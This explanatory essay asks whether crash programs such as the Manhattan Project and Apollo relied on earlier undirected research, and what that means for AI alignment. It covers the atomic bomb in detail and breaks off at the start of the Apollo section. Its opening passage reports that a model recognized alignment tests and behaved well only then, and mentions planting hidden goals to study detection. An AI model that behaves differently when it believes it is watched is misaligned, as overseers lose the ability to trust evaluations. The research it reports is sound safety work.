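# Crash programs and the earlier research they relied on: the atomic bomb, Apollo, COVID-19 vaccines and AI alignment

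## What is the argument about crash programs and basic research?

A crash program is a large, well-funded effort to reach one fixed practical goal by a deadline. The usual examples are three U.S. government programs: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War; Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon; and Operation Warp Speed, which hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. All three have become models, and politicians who want a cure for cancer or an answer to climate change tend to call for another Manhattan Project or "moonshot".

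Calls for crash programs assume that a government can decide what it wants from science, pay for it and get it. Many scientists believe instead that the most important discoveries come from undirected research, in which people try to understand something and the funder sets no practical goal. They argue that the bomb, the Moon landing and the vaccines all relied on earlier work, and that a program started before that work existed would have wasted its money.

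The disagreement now matters a good deal in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when people cannot fully check what the systems do. Neel Nanda and colleagues describe an example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). When the AI company Anthropic ran its alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, the measured rate of misbehavior fell to zero. The model had become good at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. For a while, Anthropic's test score was a poor proxy (a measurable stand-in for a property nobody can measure directly).

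The history of crash programs matters for alignment because alignment researchers may have little time. Radar relied on a theory of electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell set out in 1864, some seventy years before a British engineer proposed using radio to find aircraft (Mills and Mills, 2020, *The Science Before the War*). Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and gives extra weight to research that would be useful by then. If AI does advance that fast, alignment researchers will not have decades to build up knowledge. They will have to work with what they already know, so it would help to find out whether any crash program has succeeded that way.

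### The dispute in four steps

1. Researchers who want to do practical good should state a theory of impact, which is a path from their research to the good it is meant to do. If they cannot find one, they should work on something else.
2. Critics reply that nobody foresaw the largest payoffs of past research, so this rule would have thrown out the best of it.
3. The three crash programs look like a counterexample. Each started from a goal, paid for the work the goal required, and succeeded.
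4. Defenders of undirected research answer that the programs were spending a stock of knowledge that other people had built without any such plan. A stock of knowledge is what a program can use on its first day.

Alignment researchers mostly say "theory of change" instead of "theory of impact", the term used in the first step, and they now commonly state one when describing a project. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, gives one for the DeepMind team's style of work and estimates that 30 to 60 people do that work full-time.

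The Google DeepMind team works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and its procedure shows how the rule works in practice. A researcher might start with the hope of catching a model that schemes against its developers. One stepping-stone toward that is being able to identify hidden goals in future systems. To work toward this today, the researcher could plant a known goal in a current model and test whether other researchers, who haven't been told what it is, can find it. The team still allows open-ended exploration, but aims to limit it to about two weeks. After that, the researcher should look for a concrete task that would confirm the finding, and normally drop the project if none turns up.

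The team learned this from a disappointment. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into components that a person can read. It judged progress largely by how closely the components reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what the improvement meant. The team learned more from practical trials. For example, it had predicted that a detector built from these components would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and the prediction mostly failed. This is one team's verdict on one technique, but it is easier to believe because the team was judging its own work harshly.

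Even so, the Google DeepMind team agrees that undirected work may well produce the biggest insights, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. Its claim is about what the next researcher should work on. Because people enjoy following their curiosity, the team thinks the field probably has too much undirected work already. This claim rests on an impression of what colleagues are doing, which others have shared. An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complained that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models.

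In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic whom the other commenters call Richard argued that for the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to find a theory of impact in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory, and allowing themselves only plans that would work within ten years.

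It's a good argument against making the rule universal, but it's weak evidence about the odds, because Newton and Darwin succeeded, and plenty of people have followed their curiosity into subjects that never proved useful to anyone. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives two examples from AI. Getting computers to generate text was once a niche topic and now practically defines the field. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, went from deeply unfashionable to the center of attention around 2022. It would have been a mistake to steer students away from either topic on grounds of impact.

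Another worry is that a theory of impact is too easy to invent. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the future could go many ways, so a motivated person can pick whichever version makes the project look good. Its example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the internet. One of the system's developers defended it as alignment work on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which did much to speed up AI. If that account is right, a stated theory of impact can hide a project's real purpose, though researchers wouldn't necessarily choose better projects without one.

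Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that open-ended curiosity was, until recently, the main driver of AI progress, and so of the danger that alignment researchers now worry about. The history broadly fits this claim. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, neuroscientists, psychologists and theoreticians introduced the first artificial neural networks, and academics formalized many of the basic learning methods. AI companies could therefore draw on earlier research, but it is much less clear whether alignment researchers can do the same.

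### What the crash programs refute, and what they don't

Few of the critics mean that nobody can ever plan valuable research, a claim that a single success would refute. Richard's claim was about the most important breakthroughs, which a crash program may not need. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* makes this point about Apollo, noting that a man had already orbited the Earth when Kennedy set the goal, so the task was very hard but visibly possible. The federation concludes that a successful program needs a clear route as well as a clear goal. The argument is then about where the route came from.

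Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the war, wrote in 1945 that the wartime technologies were possible only because of "a large backlog of scientific data accumulated through basic research" in the years before. He called this knowledge "scientific capital" and warned that most war research had merely applied what scientists already knew. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, agreed about the physics. Oppenheimer (1948) wrote in *Physics in the Contemporary World* that the decisive part "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals".

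These people were in a position to know, but Bush also had a stake in the argument. He used the 1945 report to seek public money for basic research, and he had suggested it to President Roosevelt to head off a rival plan by Senator Harley Kilgore, who wanted the government to direct science toward social needs. Mills and Mills, who side with Bush, give this account themselves. They also quote Bush's sharpest modern opponent, the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who calls the idea that curiosity-driven research leads to new technology a "beautiful lie". Sarewitz credits computing and nuclear power to "the leashing of scientific creativity" to the needs of the Defense Department.

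The war gave American physicists spectacular examples of what large organized projects could do, and they rebuilt their departments accordingly. But the historian Peter Galison (1988) writes in *Physics Between War and Peace* that it remains an open question whether the lessons they drew from the war were the real reasons for their success, a caution that applies to both camps.

One problem is that tracing an invention's history can support almost any conclusion about what made it possible. Mills and Mills begin the story of the bomb in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles jiggling in water under a microscope. Einstein's explanation of the motion in 1905 helped establish that atoms exist, which led on to nuclear physics. Mills and Mills call the Manhattan Project "inconceivable" without this history. That may be true, but the same method could trace the bomb to the microscope,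 and the microscope to spectacle makers, who had a very practical goal. The argument needs definitions and a stricter test than whether one development led to another.

### Kinds of research

Research can be classified by why it is funded, as undirected or mission-directed, or by what it is meant to produce, which may be an understanding of nature, a use for that understanding, or a working system. People often confuse these two distinctions. The examples from logic and radar below come from Mills and Mills.

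George Boole's algebra of logic, published in 1847, is a pure case of undirected research. Boole wanted to describe the mathematics of human thought and had no machine in mind. Ninety years later, Claude Shannon showed that the same algebra describes electrical switching circuits, and digital computers depend on that result.

Mission-directed research is basic or applied research that someone pays for because a particular practical goal requires it. In 1935, for example, the British Air Ministry wanted a death ray. The engineer Robert Watson-Watt asked a junior colleague, Arnold Wilkins, to calculate how much radio energy it would take to heat a human body's worth of blood to fever temperature from a kilometer away. It would have taken far too much, but Wilkins suggested that radio waves might bounce off aircraft and reveal their position, and that idea became British radar.

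Applied research means finding ways to use knowledge for a practical purpose. For example, Watson-Watt had already been working on locating thunderstorms with a rotating antenna and a display screen. Engineering means designing and building the working system, in this case Chain Home, the network of radar stations that guarded the British coast when war began.

Mission-directed research can be basic research. A physicist who measures how uranium absorbs neutrons because bomb designers need the number is discovering a fact about nature, even though the bomb program funds the work.

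The thunderstorm work shows that research done before a program began was not necessarily undirected. It was done before anyone thought of radar, so a radar program could count it as existing knowledge, but it was practical work intended for a different use. In the same article that credited the laboratories and journals, Oppenheimer wrote that science has often grown in response to technological and even economic needs, and that the most abstract research owes its existence partly to things people made for practical ends. The case for undirected research therefore has to show both that a program relied on earlier knowledge and where that knowledge came from.

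Some cases fall in between. According to an interview in the archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, Karl Compton, the new president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put new emphasis on basic science around 1930 so that it would support engineering in the long run, without letting short-term technological goals dominate. The resulting research counts as undirected because no particular practical goal governed it. But Compton did plan to build up a stock of research, without planning what it would contain.

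### A ledger and three tests

A program's stock of knowledge has four parts. It helps to assess them separately, because a program can have a lot of one and almost none of another. The British radar program had some of each in 1935.

| Part of the stock | What it holds | Radar in 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Explanations that predict what will happen | Maxwell's account of electromagnetic waves |
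| Measurements | Observed facts and numbers | Postal workers' reports that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals |
| Working techniques | Methods and instruments that already work at some scale | Watson-Watt's antenna and display for finding thunderstorms |
| Trained people | Those who can put the rest to use | Radio specialists such as Watson-Watt and Wilkins |

The easiest contribution of basic research to overlook is the people it trains. Galison reports that in 1944 the Harvard physicist Edwin Kemble argued that the war had shown how useful "men trained in pure physics" could be when an emergency turned them to applications. Kemble was lobbying for a bigger department, but his observation is still sound. A study may teach someone how to run an experiment even if no later program uses its results.

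For any item in the ledger, three questions show how far a program depended on undirected research:

1. Did the program use it?
2. Could the program have produced it in time?
3. Would it have existed without undirected research?

If we count only the research that a crash program used, we can leave out most of the distant work that led to it. Brown's observations of jiggling particles from pollen grains helped convince scientists that atoms were real, but it is hard to think of a decision in bomb design that required consulting them. The list of research the bomb relied on should therefore include atomic theory but not Brown's observations.

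A crash program can sometimes start without a technique it needs and develop it along the way. According to the Federation of American Scientists, existing methods for reading DNA could not have scaled up to the whole genome when the Human Genome Project began, so the project first had to pay for better ones. But whether a missing technique is within reach is much harder to judge in advance than in hindsight. Early radar could misplace a target by miles because it lacked a powerful source of short radio waves. Dozens of industrial laboratories had been looking for such a source since the 1920s, for use in communications, before two physicists at the University of Birmingham invented the cavity magnetron in 1939. Americans independently invented a similar device, Mills and Mills note, which suggests the invention was within reach by then, but nobody in 1935 could have promised it by a given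 date.

The question about origins is the hardest, since nobody can rerun history without Maxwell or Boole. Leaders of a mission can only ask for things they can describe, and before Maxwell no air ministry could have ordered a search for radio waves. The case of Boole's algebra seems less clear. By the 1930s engineers had machines full of electrical switches and good reason to want a mathematics for them, and they might have worked one out without him.

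An item supports the full rejoinder only if the program used it, could not have made it in time, and would never have had it without undirected research. If the program needed the item on its first day, but a slower mission-directed effort would have supplied it anyway, then crash programs do need a stock of earlier research, and a funder with a goal in mind can start building one. That would be fairly good news for alignment, provided the funder starts early enough.

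## How much of the atomic bomb's science existed before the Manhattan Project?

Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the hard scientific work behind the atomic bomb was over before the Manhattan Project started. By their account, the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and had to add "very little nuclear physics" of its own. They use this to explain the project's speed. It began in the summer of 1942, when the U.S. Army took over a smaller civilian effort, and its scientists tested a bomb about three years later, in July 1945.

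If they are right, the bomb is a clear example of a crash program using knowledge that other people had built up. But nearly four years passed between the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938 and Groves's appointment. For most of that time, scientists in Britain and the United States were already working toward a bomb on small budgets. Their findings predated the Manhattan Project, although many came from research directed at a bomb. This section therefore assesses what was known in mid-1940, when physicists had largely stopped publishing on the subject, and again in September 1942.

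### What anyone could read by 1940

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's official history of the bomb project, Smyth (1945) calls the neutron "practically the theme song of this whole project". The neutron is a particle in the atomic nucleus. Because it has no electric charge, nuclei don't repel it, so physicists could use it to get inside even the heaviest ones.

Nobody who found the neutron was looking for a weapon. In 1930 Walther Bothe and Herbert Becker, in Germany, noticed that beryllium gave off an unusually penetrating radiation when particles from polonium struck it. They took it for gamma rays. In Paris, Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot showed in 1932 that the radiation could knock protons out of paraffin, and later that year James Chadwick, in England, showed that only an uncharged particle about as heavy as a proton would explain the results. (Martin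 and Halina date the discovery to 1930, the year of the German experiment.)

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team split uranium by bombarding it with neutrons, but thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the uranium had split, but she had no proof and few people took notice. Leading physicists puzzled over the results for four years, until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, where they expected heavy ones. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the explanation within weeks.

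During those four years, the physicist Leo Szilard was looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, in which each atomic reaction sets off more than one other. He had thought of the idea in 1933, as a Hungarian living in London. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that he saw at once that it could mean atomic power and atomic bombs, partly because he had read an H. G. Wells novel about them. He gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Szilard was right about the impact a chain reaction could have, but the element was found by people who were studying uranium simply because it puzzled them.

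Szilard's search is about the closest historical test we have of whether the knowledge would have existed without undirected research. The test is imperfect because Szilard was one man with little money, and a better-funded program could have tested the elements one by one until it reached uranium. But Fermi's team had already tested uranium in 1934 and misinterpreted the results, so money alone might not have helped.

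Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction came easily. Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another. Nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by December 1939. Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, and leading American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused, so most of the work continued to appear for another year. In the spring of 1940, American scientists formed a committee to screen papers before publication, an arrangement that Smyth stresses was entirely voluntary.

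Scientific journals had already published a good deal about uranium fission before the Manhattan Project. Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, forms of an element with the same chemistry but slightly different masses. The journals had reported that slow neutrons split the rare isotope, uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of the mixture, but not the common one, uranium-238. They had also reported how much energy each fission released, and that it freed between one and three new neutrons on average. Physicists had also worked out that uranium-238 would probably turn into a new element, number 94, after capturing a neutron, and that this element, later named plutonium, would probably undergo fission too.

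Smyth later judged that "all the prerequisites to a serious attack on the problem" were at hand in 1940. He also wrote that the subject was in too many respects "an art, rather than a science". Measurements had gaps, the theory rested on unverified assumptions, and equally able physicists made different predictions. Physicists knew enough to begin serious work on the problem, but much less than they needed to solve it. In June 1940, nobody had produced a chain reaction or knew for certain that one was achievable.

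Smyth's book is a slightly skewed guide to what mattered most, although he had worked on the project and knew the material well. Groves commissioned it to set out what scientists could discuss after the war and what they had to keep secret. Most of the physics was already public, but the book left out the hardest parts of the bomb's engineering. Martin and Halina think this kind of secrecy helped create the popular belief that the bomb was a triumph of physics.

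### An estimate that was wrong and still good enough

In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist from Berlin who had settled in Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. He put no numbers into it because the measurements were too rough. Around February 1940 Frisch, by then also a refugee in Birmingham, asked him what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. Using the formula and some guesses, they estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams. Reed (2025) explains in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that the modern figure is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times their estimate.

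Frisch and Peierls went wrong because they greatly overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. A much lower measured value already existed. According to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), Chadwick knew of it and realized that their estimate had to be too small. They seem to have missed the measurement, although they knew a paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler that should have led them to it.

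The 600-gram estimate was wrong but still mattered, because people had previously believed that a bomb would need far more uranium. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot's, had published an estimate of 44 tons. A government deciding whether to take the idea seriously mainly needed to know whether a bomb could fit in an airplane, and it could with either 600 grams or the correct figure of 46 kilograms. The error had a greater effect on the expected cost. Separating more uranium-235 takes more work, so the low estimate made the project look far cheaper than it was.

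Frisch later said that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. Fearing this, he and Peierls wrote up their reasoning for the British government, which responded by forming a group of scientists called the MAUD Committee. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), the committee's job was to examine the properties of uranium-235, ways of enriching uranium and the design of reactors.

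The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In little more than a year, the physicists had greatly improved their estimate of the uranium-235 needed, which was now too low by a factor of only five or six compared with what the first uranium bomb used. But they still had very little idea of what it would take to build the factories. The committee thought that a plant to make the material would cost $20 million, and by Ord's reckoning the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

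The American effort was slower. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after receiving a letter that Szilard had persuaded Einstein to sign. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, moved cautiously. When the British sent the MAUD report, Briggs filed it without showing it to the other scientists. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence what the British had found.

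Meanwhile Vannevar Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent opinion. Its committee ended up writing three reviews in 1941:

- In May it judged that fission was unlikely to matter militarily within two years, and gave most of its attention to atomic power.
- In July it passed on news from Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, where researchers had made element 94 and confirmed that it underwent fission.
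- In November it concluded that a uranium bomb would work, and that an all-out effort could produce bombs in three or four years.

Reed (2020) notes in *Piles of piles* that the bombing of Hiroshima came exactly three years and nine months after the date on the November review. The committee's cost estimate was much less accurate. It expected a cost of roughly $80 million to $130 million, and the final bill was at least fourteen times as high, though that bill also covered a plutonium bomb, which the review had left out. The committee could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.

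According to Smyth, the committee hadn't seen the MAUD report, so British and American scientists judged the prospects independently. This is good evidence for Martin and Halina's view, because it shows that by late 1941 the existing science was solid enough for two groups to reach the same correct conclusion about whether a bomb could work.

### The stock in September 1942

The research of 1939–42 cost very little. It began with $1,500 from the U.S. Navy in March 1939, which helped Fermi, by then at Columbia University, measure how graphite absorbs neutrons. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 in projects, when a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Ord puts the total for the three years before the government fully committed at about $15 million.

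Much of this work went into "piles", stacks of graphite and uranium that developed into the first reactors. The graphite was a moderator, a material that slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Physicists judged a pile by its multiplication factor, *k*, the ratio of new neutrons to the neutrons that were there before. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the fall of 1941 Fermi reported a value of 0.87. Smyth writes that everyone agreed purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it, but nobody could promise that it would reach 1.

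According to Smyth, physicists almost completely understood the theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction by the end of 1941, and only the numbers and the technology were uncertain. They could get the numbers only by building one pile after another. In the spring of 1942, Fermi's group reached a neutron multiplication factor of 0.918 by changing the shape of the uranium lumps and driving out moisture. A self-sustaining reaction requires a factor of at least 1, which they first passed that summer with very pure uranium oxide. Reed counts about 90 wartime and early postwar piles in six countries, some 60 of them American. The first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile took place in Chicago on December 2, 1942, more than two months after Groves took over the project.

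| Part of the stock | Public by mid-1940 | Added by 1942 through work toward a bomb or reactor | Missing in September 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Fission; the possibility of a chain reaction; the prediction that element 94 would undergo fission | Critical-mass calculations; a nearly complete theory of slow chain reactions | An understanding of how to make a plutonium bomb work |
| Measurements | Which isotope slow neutrons split; rough neutron counts | Neutron absorption in graphite; proof that plutonium undergoes fission | The amount of material for a bomb; the behavior of reactor-made plutonium |
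| Working techniques | Particle accelerators; methods for slowing neutrons and for handling tiny chemical samples | Test piles; isotope separation on a laboratory scale | A self-sustaining reaction; factories for uranium-235 and plutonium |
| Trained people | Nuclear physicists and radiochemists, many of them refugees | Research teams at Columbia, Chicago, Berkeley and Princeton | Specialists from outside nuclear physics |

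Martin and Halina can count everything in the two middle columns as science that existed before the project. Someone who wants to credit undirected research can count only the first of those columns, and not quite all of it, because Szilard and Fermi already had chain reactions in mind when they published in 1939.

The work on plutonium shows how closely the two kinds of research could depend on each other. In the summer of 1940, colleagues urged the Berkeley group to use its cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, to make plutonium (element 94) and test whether it would undergo fission. This mission-directed research took less than a year because Lawrence had already built a powerful cyclotron for studying the nucleus and had people who knew how to run it.

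### What the project had to find out for itself

"Of theory there was a great deal, of proven knowledge, not much," Groves later wrote. Three weeks into running the Manhattan Project, he met the scientists in Chicago and asked how accurately they could estimate the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him their estimate was right within a factor of ten. Groves had to plan factories on that basis. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes him comparing himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

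Getting better numbers was tedious but straightforward, because the physicists knew what they needed to measure. Plutonium was harder, because in 1942 it existed only in amounts too small to see, and the project needed an industrial process for extracting it from intensely radioactive uranium. Chemists in Chicago studied twelve possible processes. Many topics in their 1943 research program were, in Smyth's words, "whole fields of investigation" that could have taken years, so the chemists had to choose the few questions whose answers the factories needed most urgently.

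The project also learned about reactor poisoning, in which a product of fission absorbs so many neutrons that it can stall a reactor. Officials considered this valuable enough to keep secret after the war, but the first printing of Smyth's book included a sentence about it, which they removed from the next printing. Ord reports that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion and realized that the subject must be important.

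The worst surprise came in 1944. Scientists at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer's laboratory in New Mexico, had put most of their effort into a plutonium bomb with the simplest design, which they called the gun method. They had tested plutonium from the Berkeley cyclotron, but when they received the first samples from a reactor in April, they found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often. By July they were sure that the gun method would never work with reactor plutonium.

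Nobody could have looked up or measured the rate of spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium in 1942, because no reactor had yet made any. Frisch and Peierls had mentioned the general danger of spontaneous fission in 1940, but they were writing about uranium. Ord suggests that not knowing the rate may have helped, because the project's leaders might have abandoned the attempt if they had known in advance how hard a plutonium bomb would be.

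Instead, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in two weeks around implosion, a much more difficult alternative that a small group had been studying as a backup. Lenfle notes that implosion required the Los Alamos scientists to work on hydrodynamics, the physics of flowing matter, which most of them knew less well than nuclear physics. They didn't settle on a design until about February 1945, and the remaining doubts were so serious that Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium on a test.

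### Paying for several routes at once

The backup existed because the project's leaders had decided early not to trust their own judgment about which approach was best. In spring 1942 there were five candidate methods for producing bomb material. James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy, told Bush that all five looked equally promising but would surely take different amounts of time. If they dropped some now, he said, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

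Groves took the same view. He said the project should build both methods when one was good and another was promising. The project pursued both uranium and plutonium, worked on more than one way of separating uranium, and studied several kinds of bomb. It also started building factories before finishing the research they depended on. Critics of government programs would normally call much of this duplication.

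Lenfle finds the best explanation of the strategy in a 1959 paper by Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation. Nelson argued that pursuing parallel routes makes sense when people know too little science to choose confidently between them and have too little time to try them one by one. When time isn't pressing, he added, they should do more background research before starting development. On this view, the Manhattan Project paid for several routes because it had no time to learn which would work. This worked only because it had a short list of plausible routes, most of which came from the physics of the 1930s.

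Trying everything in parallel was not enough by itself. In the summer of 1944 the project had plutonium but no bomb design that could use it, and a workable design for a uranium bomb but far too little uranium-235. The leaders solved this by changing the plan. Oppenheimer suggested that a separation process they had earlier passed over could supply the other plants with partly enriched uranium, and Groves had a factory for it built within months. The separation methods, which had competed for two years, were then used in sequence, with each one's output feeding the next.

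In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch (2010) say that the Manhattan Project and other early projects began with missions "beyond the currently possible" and found their solutions through parallel trials and trial and error. Both study management and want today's managers to plan less rigidly, so they have reason to stress how much the project's scientists didn't know. But the events of 1944 still support their account. If planners had assumed in 1942 that the science was complete, the project would have ended with a useless stock of plutonium.

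Working at speed also made the programs miss ideas. The American, British and Soviet programs all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work using engineering techniques that had been available all along, and these centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord thinks the American and Soviet teams had committed to a basic design too soon and then only adjusted the details.

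### What the budget leaves out

According to Ord, the whole American program took 6.5 years from the discovery of fission to the first bombs and cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The government was hardly involved for the first half year. It then made a minor commitment for three years, spending $15 million in total, and a major commitment for another three, spending more than a hundred times as much. About two-thirds of the money went to construction, and only about 8 percent went to all the scientific work, theoretical and practical.

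Ord warns against concluding from that 8 percent that the project was nearly all engineering. He divides what the bomb required into "insight", in which a few very talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", which a government can buy with money and labor. Scientists' salaries were cheap compared with factories, so insight looks minor in a budget. But the United States could not have hired many more first-rate physicists at any price between 1939 and 1945, because they take longer than that to train, and radar and other military projects needed the same people.

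The budget also starts in 1939, so it includes nothing for the experiments of Chadwick, Fermi and Hahn, or for the universities that trained everyone involved. Ord's top grade for the difficulty of a step covers both many years of inquiry by scientists around the world and the largest industrial project anyone had ever undertaken, although their costs were very different.

The same figures can also be used against Martin and Halina's view. Eight percent of $1.83 billion is nearly $150 million, about ten times what the government had spent on the whole effort in the three years of minor commitment. Some of this paid for work closer to engineering than to science. Even so, a project that inherited all its hard science doesn't usually spend ten times as much on research as its predecessors.

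Martin and Halina's claim holds up best if it is limited to nuclear physics, as they phrase it in places. The known principles of fission did not change during the war, and the biggest new problems were in chemistry, metallurgy and hydrodynamics. By 1942 scientists had done enough science to know that a bomb was possible, and they could say exactly what would count as success, an advantage that Martin and Halina rightly stress. They had not done all the science needed to build one, and for plutonium they had barely begun. A single readiness score for the project in 1942 would have hidden this difference between the uranium and plutonium routes.

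### Five countries and the same journals

Ord points out that the war provided something close to a natural experiment. The five major powers he examines (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) all started programs, and scientists in all five could read what had been published before 1940. Ord finds that the programs differed in what their scientists understood, as well as in money and materials, which suggests that the published science did not contain everything hard.

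Three questions separated them. The first was whether a uranium bomb had to rely on fast neutrons, since a reaction with slow ones would blow the material apart too early. The other two were whether graphite would work as a reactor moderator and how to arrange the uranium inside it. Unenriched uranium will sustain a reaction if it is placed in the graphite as separate lumps in a regular lattice, but not if the two are evenly mixed.

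| Program | Fast neutrons for a bomb | Graphite | Arrangement of the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Missed for two years, until the British explained it | Suitable, and available in pure form | Szilard hit on the lattice in July 1939 |
| Britain | Understood in early 1940 | Rejected after a wrong measurement | Used an even mixture with heavy water in a 1940 test |
| Germany | Disputed | Rejected in 1941, for disputed reasons | Mostly layers until February 1945 |
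| Soviet Union | Understood | Measured correctly, and published in 1940 | Considered only even mixtures until 1943 |

Japan's program had grown quickly to about 100 researchers after 1941, but it had a more basic problem, which was a shortage of uranium.

The Soviet case is the clearest example of a missing insight. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures of uranium and moderator, calculated correctly that these would need enriched uranium, and put reactors aside. In March 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. The physicists needed little more than this news to reconsider the arrangement, and they almost immediately found the lattice, in which lumps of uranium are spaced throughout the moderator.

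*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) casts doubt on the usual account, repeated by both Ord and Reed, that a faulty measurement by Bothe in January 1941 led Germany to abandon graphite. Without graphite, the Germans had to rely on heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. Park, Herzele and Koeth reran Bothe's experiment in a modern computer simulation and found that German and American physicists had both used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which threw off their results by about 20 percent. After this error was corrected, Bothe's data matched a German graphite containing a small amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

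German graphite was in fact unsuitable. It held roughly two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the American grades, largely because American manufacturers had access to exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Bothe mistakenly blamed the carbon itself. A colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, detected boron in the graphite some months later, but Bothe apparently never learned of the result directly. If the Germans had understood the problem better, they might have looked for purer carbon, but they would still have had to find it during the war.

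It is similarly unclear whether the Germans considered a fast-neutron bomb. Ord says the evidence suggests they never did, but *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) describes an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in the spring of 1942 that put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. That range is hard to explain unless whoever produced it had fast neutrons in mind. Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading theorist, may have supplied it, although he also gave estimates as high as several tons. The American reviewers had estimated 2 to 100 kilograms a few months earlier.

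The comparison also shows that published results can go unused. The Soviet measurement of graphite appeared in the *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, where German physicists seem to have overlooked it. In 1940, the same journal published an American team's discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists recognized the discovery's importance three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. A program can use a published result only when someone there sees what it is for, and that usually takes the right training.

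Germany had driven many of those people away. According to Ord, half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933 emigrated. Frisch and Peierls, both refugees, prompted the British program with their memorandum, but the government barred them as foreigners from sitting on the committee it created in response.

Still, knowledge alone can't explain why Germany fell so far behind. In April 1942 its physicists measured a net gain of neutrons in a test reactor, about three months before Fermi's group did. That June, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. The Americans had no proven large-scale method either, but they had several that worked in the laboratory and decided to build factories for more than one. Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket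 than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a comparable effort.

Five programs are a small sample, and they were far from independent. The British taught the Americans about fast neutrons, the Americans later corrected the British on graphite, and the Soviet Union spied on both. Only the United States made a full commitment during the war, so nobody knows whether enough money would have helped a less knowledgeable team overcome its mistakes. The Soviet Union made a full commitment after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949, but by then its spies had delivered about 10,000 pages of foreign research, according to one Soviet estimate.

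## Was Apollo engineering built on settled science?

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. By then, one American had been to space, for 15 minutes. NASA, the civilian space agency, met the goal in July 1969.

People often explain this success by calling Apollo "only engineering". They argue that physicists had known the relevant laws since Newton, so NASA had nothing to discover. An essay in Communications of the ACM argues more carefully that a project with a fixed deadline can't depend on scientific breakthroughs, because they don't arrive on a timetable. On this view, such a project can only spend money on making existing technology more powerful, more reliable or smaller than anyone would normally pay for.

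That describes most of Apollo well, but it leaves out who had paid for the existing technology. It also fits the engines in the Moon rocket's first stage poorly, because engineers made them safe without fully understanding why their fix worked.

### The physics of a trip to the Moon

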